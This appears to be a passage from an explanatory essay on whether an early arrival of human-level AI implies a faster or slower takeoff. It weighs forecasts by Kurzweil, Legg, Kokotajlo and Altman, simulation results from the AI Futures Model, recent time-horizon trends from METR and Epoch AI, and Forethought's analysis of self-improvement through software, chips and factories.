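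If human-level AI arrives near one of the old dates, people may conclude that the believers in hard takeoff were right. The AI Futures Project thinks the early forecasts based on the brain's computing power have held up surprisingly well, especially those of Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg. Since 2001, Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028. But Kurzweil and Vinge expected very different takeoffs, and an arrival in 2029 would fit both Kurzweil's forecast and Vinge's window, so the date alone couldn't show which of them was right about speed.

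An early arrival might still be some evidence for a fast takeoff, if the same causes produce both. In the AI Futures Model, doublings shorten at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 model in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. If AI is good at speeding up research before that point, it tends to be good at it afterwards. Some of the link also comes from the team's assumption that coding ability and research taste would improve together.

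Of the same simulations, 83% lack such sharply shortening doublings, but the share is only 65% among those that reach the coder in 2027. Learning that the doublings will not shorten that sharply therefore lowers the chance of a 2027 arrival by about a fifth, for example from 10% to 8%. Cotra also thinks that slower takeoffs probably go with later dates. Gradual progress is a legitimate reason to forecast a later arrival, but the adjustment is small and depends on the model's assumptions.

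Kokotajlo doubts that the model has even the direction right. He suspects that a late takeoff could be extremely fast, because vast amounts of computing power would have accumulated by then. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has used the same idea to argue for moving quickly now. Of the four combinations of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff, he considers short timelines and slow takeoff the safest, partly because an early arrival would leave less spare hardware. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that only a few companies are now at the frontier, so they could more easily agree to slow down during takeoff. One reader objected that a company can't just choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. If so, hurrying would bring the danger sooner without making takeoff more gradual.

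There are reasonable arguments both that an early arrival makes takeoff faster and that it makes takeoff slower. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### Recent evidence

Most of the recent evidence is about the arrival date. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. At that pace, it would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, between late 2028 and the spring of 2029.

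*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated slightly faster growth of about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once developers could no longer rapidly increase the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also found a clear acceleration from 2024 in several measures of ability, but warned that the acceleration might be limited to work with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics.

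These trends make an early arrival more likely, but they are much weaker evidence about takeoff, because they describe AI that still depends mostly on human researchers to improve it. The steady doubling could continue past human level, speed up or run into obstacles.

The extent to which AI already helps AI research bears on both the speed of takeoff and its arrival date. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project noted that many AI researchers said AI was speeding up their work, but that the real size of the effect was unclear. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility that AI would substantially accelerate research at an earlier stage than the company's argument allowed.

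If AI doubled the pace of research before reaching human level, ten years of work would take five, and human-level AI would arrive sooner. The doubling would also show that the feedback had started early, which Christiano expected but Yudkowsky's picture of a small team in a basement did not suggest. But a twofold speed-up is far from enough for a hard takeoff. If AI never accelerated research by more than that, the 118 years of human work in the 2025 takeoff forecast would take 59 years. A takeoff of months requires the speed-up to keep growing, and a single measurement of its size doesn't show whether it will.

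Evidence about diminishing returns is more useful here, because it concerns only speed. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, considers whether doubling the effort that goes into AI more than doubles the result. If it does, each round of self-improvement takes less time than the last. Forethought puts the probability of this at about 50% if AI improves only its own software, 75% if it also designs better chips and 90% if robots also build the chips and factories. But each step also brings longer delays, because training a new model takes about three months, getting a new chip design into production takes many months and building a factory takes years. If software alone is not enough, takeoff could begin at roughly the pace of the early 2020s and still become extremely fast years later.

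A single forecaster can also give very different-looking figures in answer to different questions. Suppose, for example, that someone sees a 10% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2030, and has a median of 2045 for the full automation of work. The first figure is the chance of early arrival and fast progress together, so it can't be higher than the forecaster's chance of human-level AI by then. The second is a date for a different event, so quoting only that one would leave out the 10% chance of an explosion within about three years.
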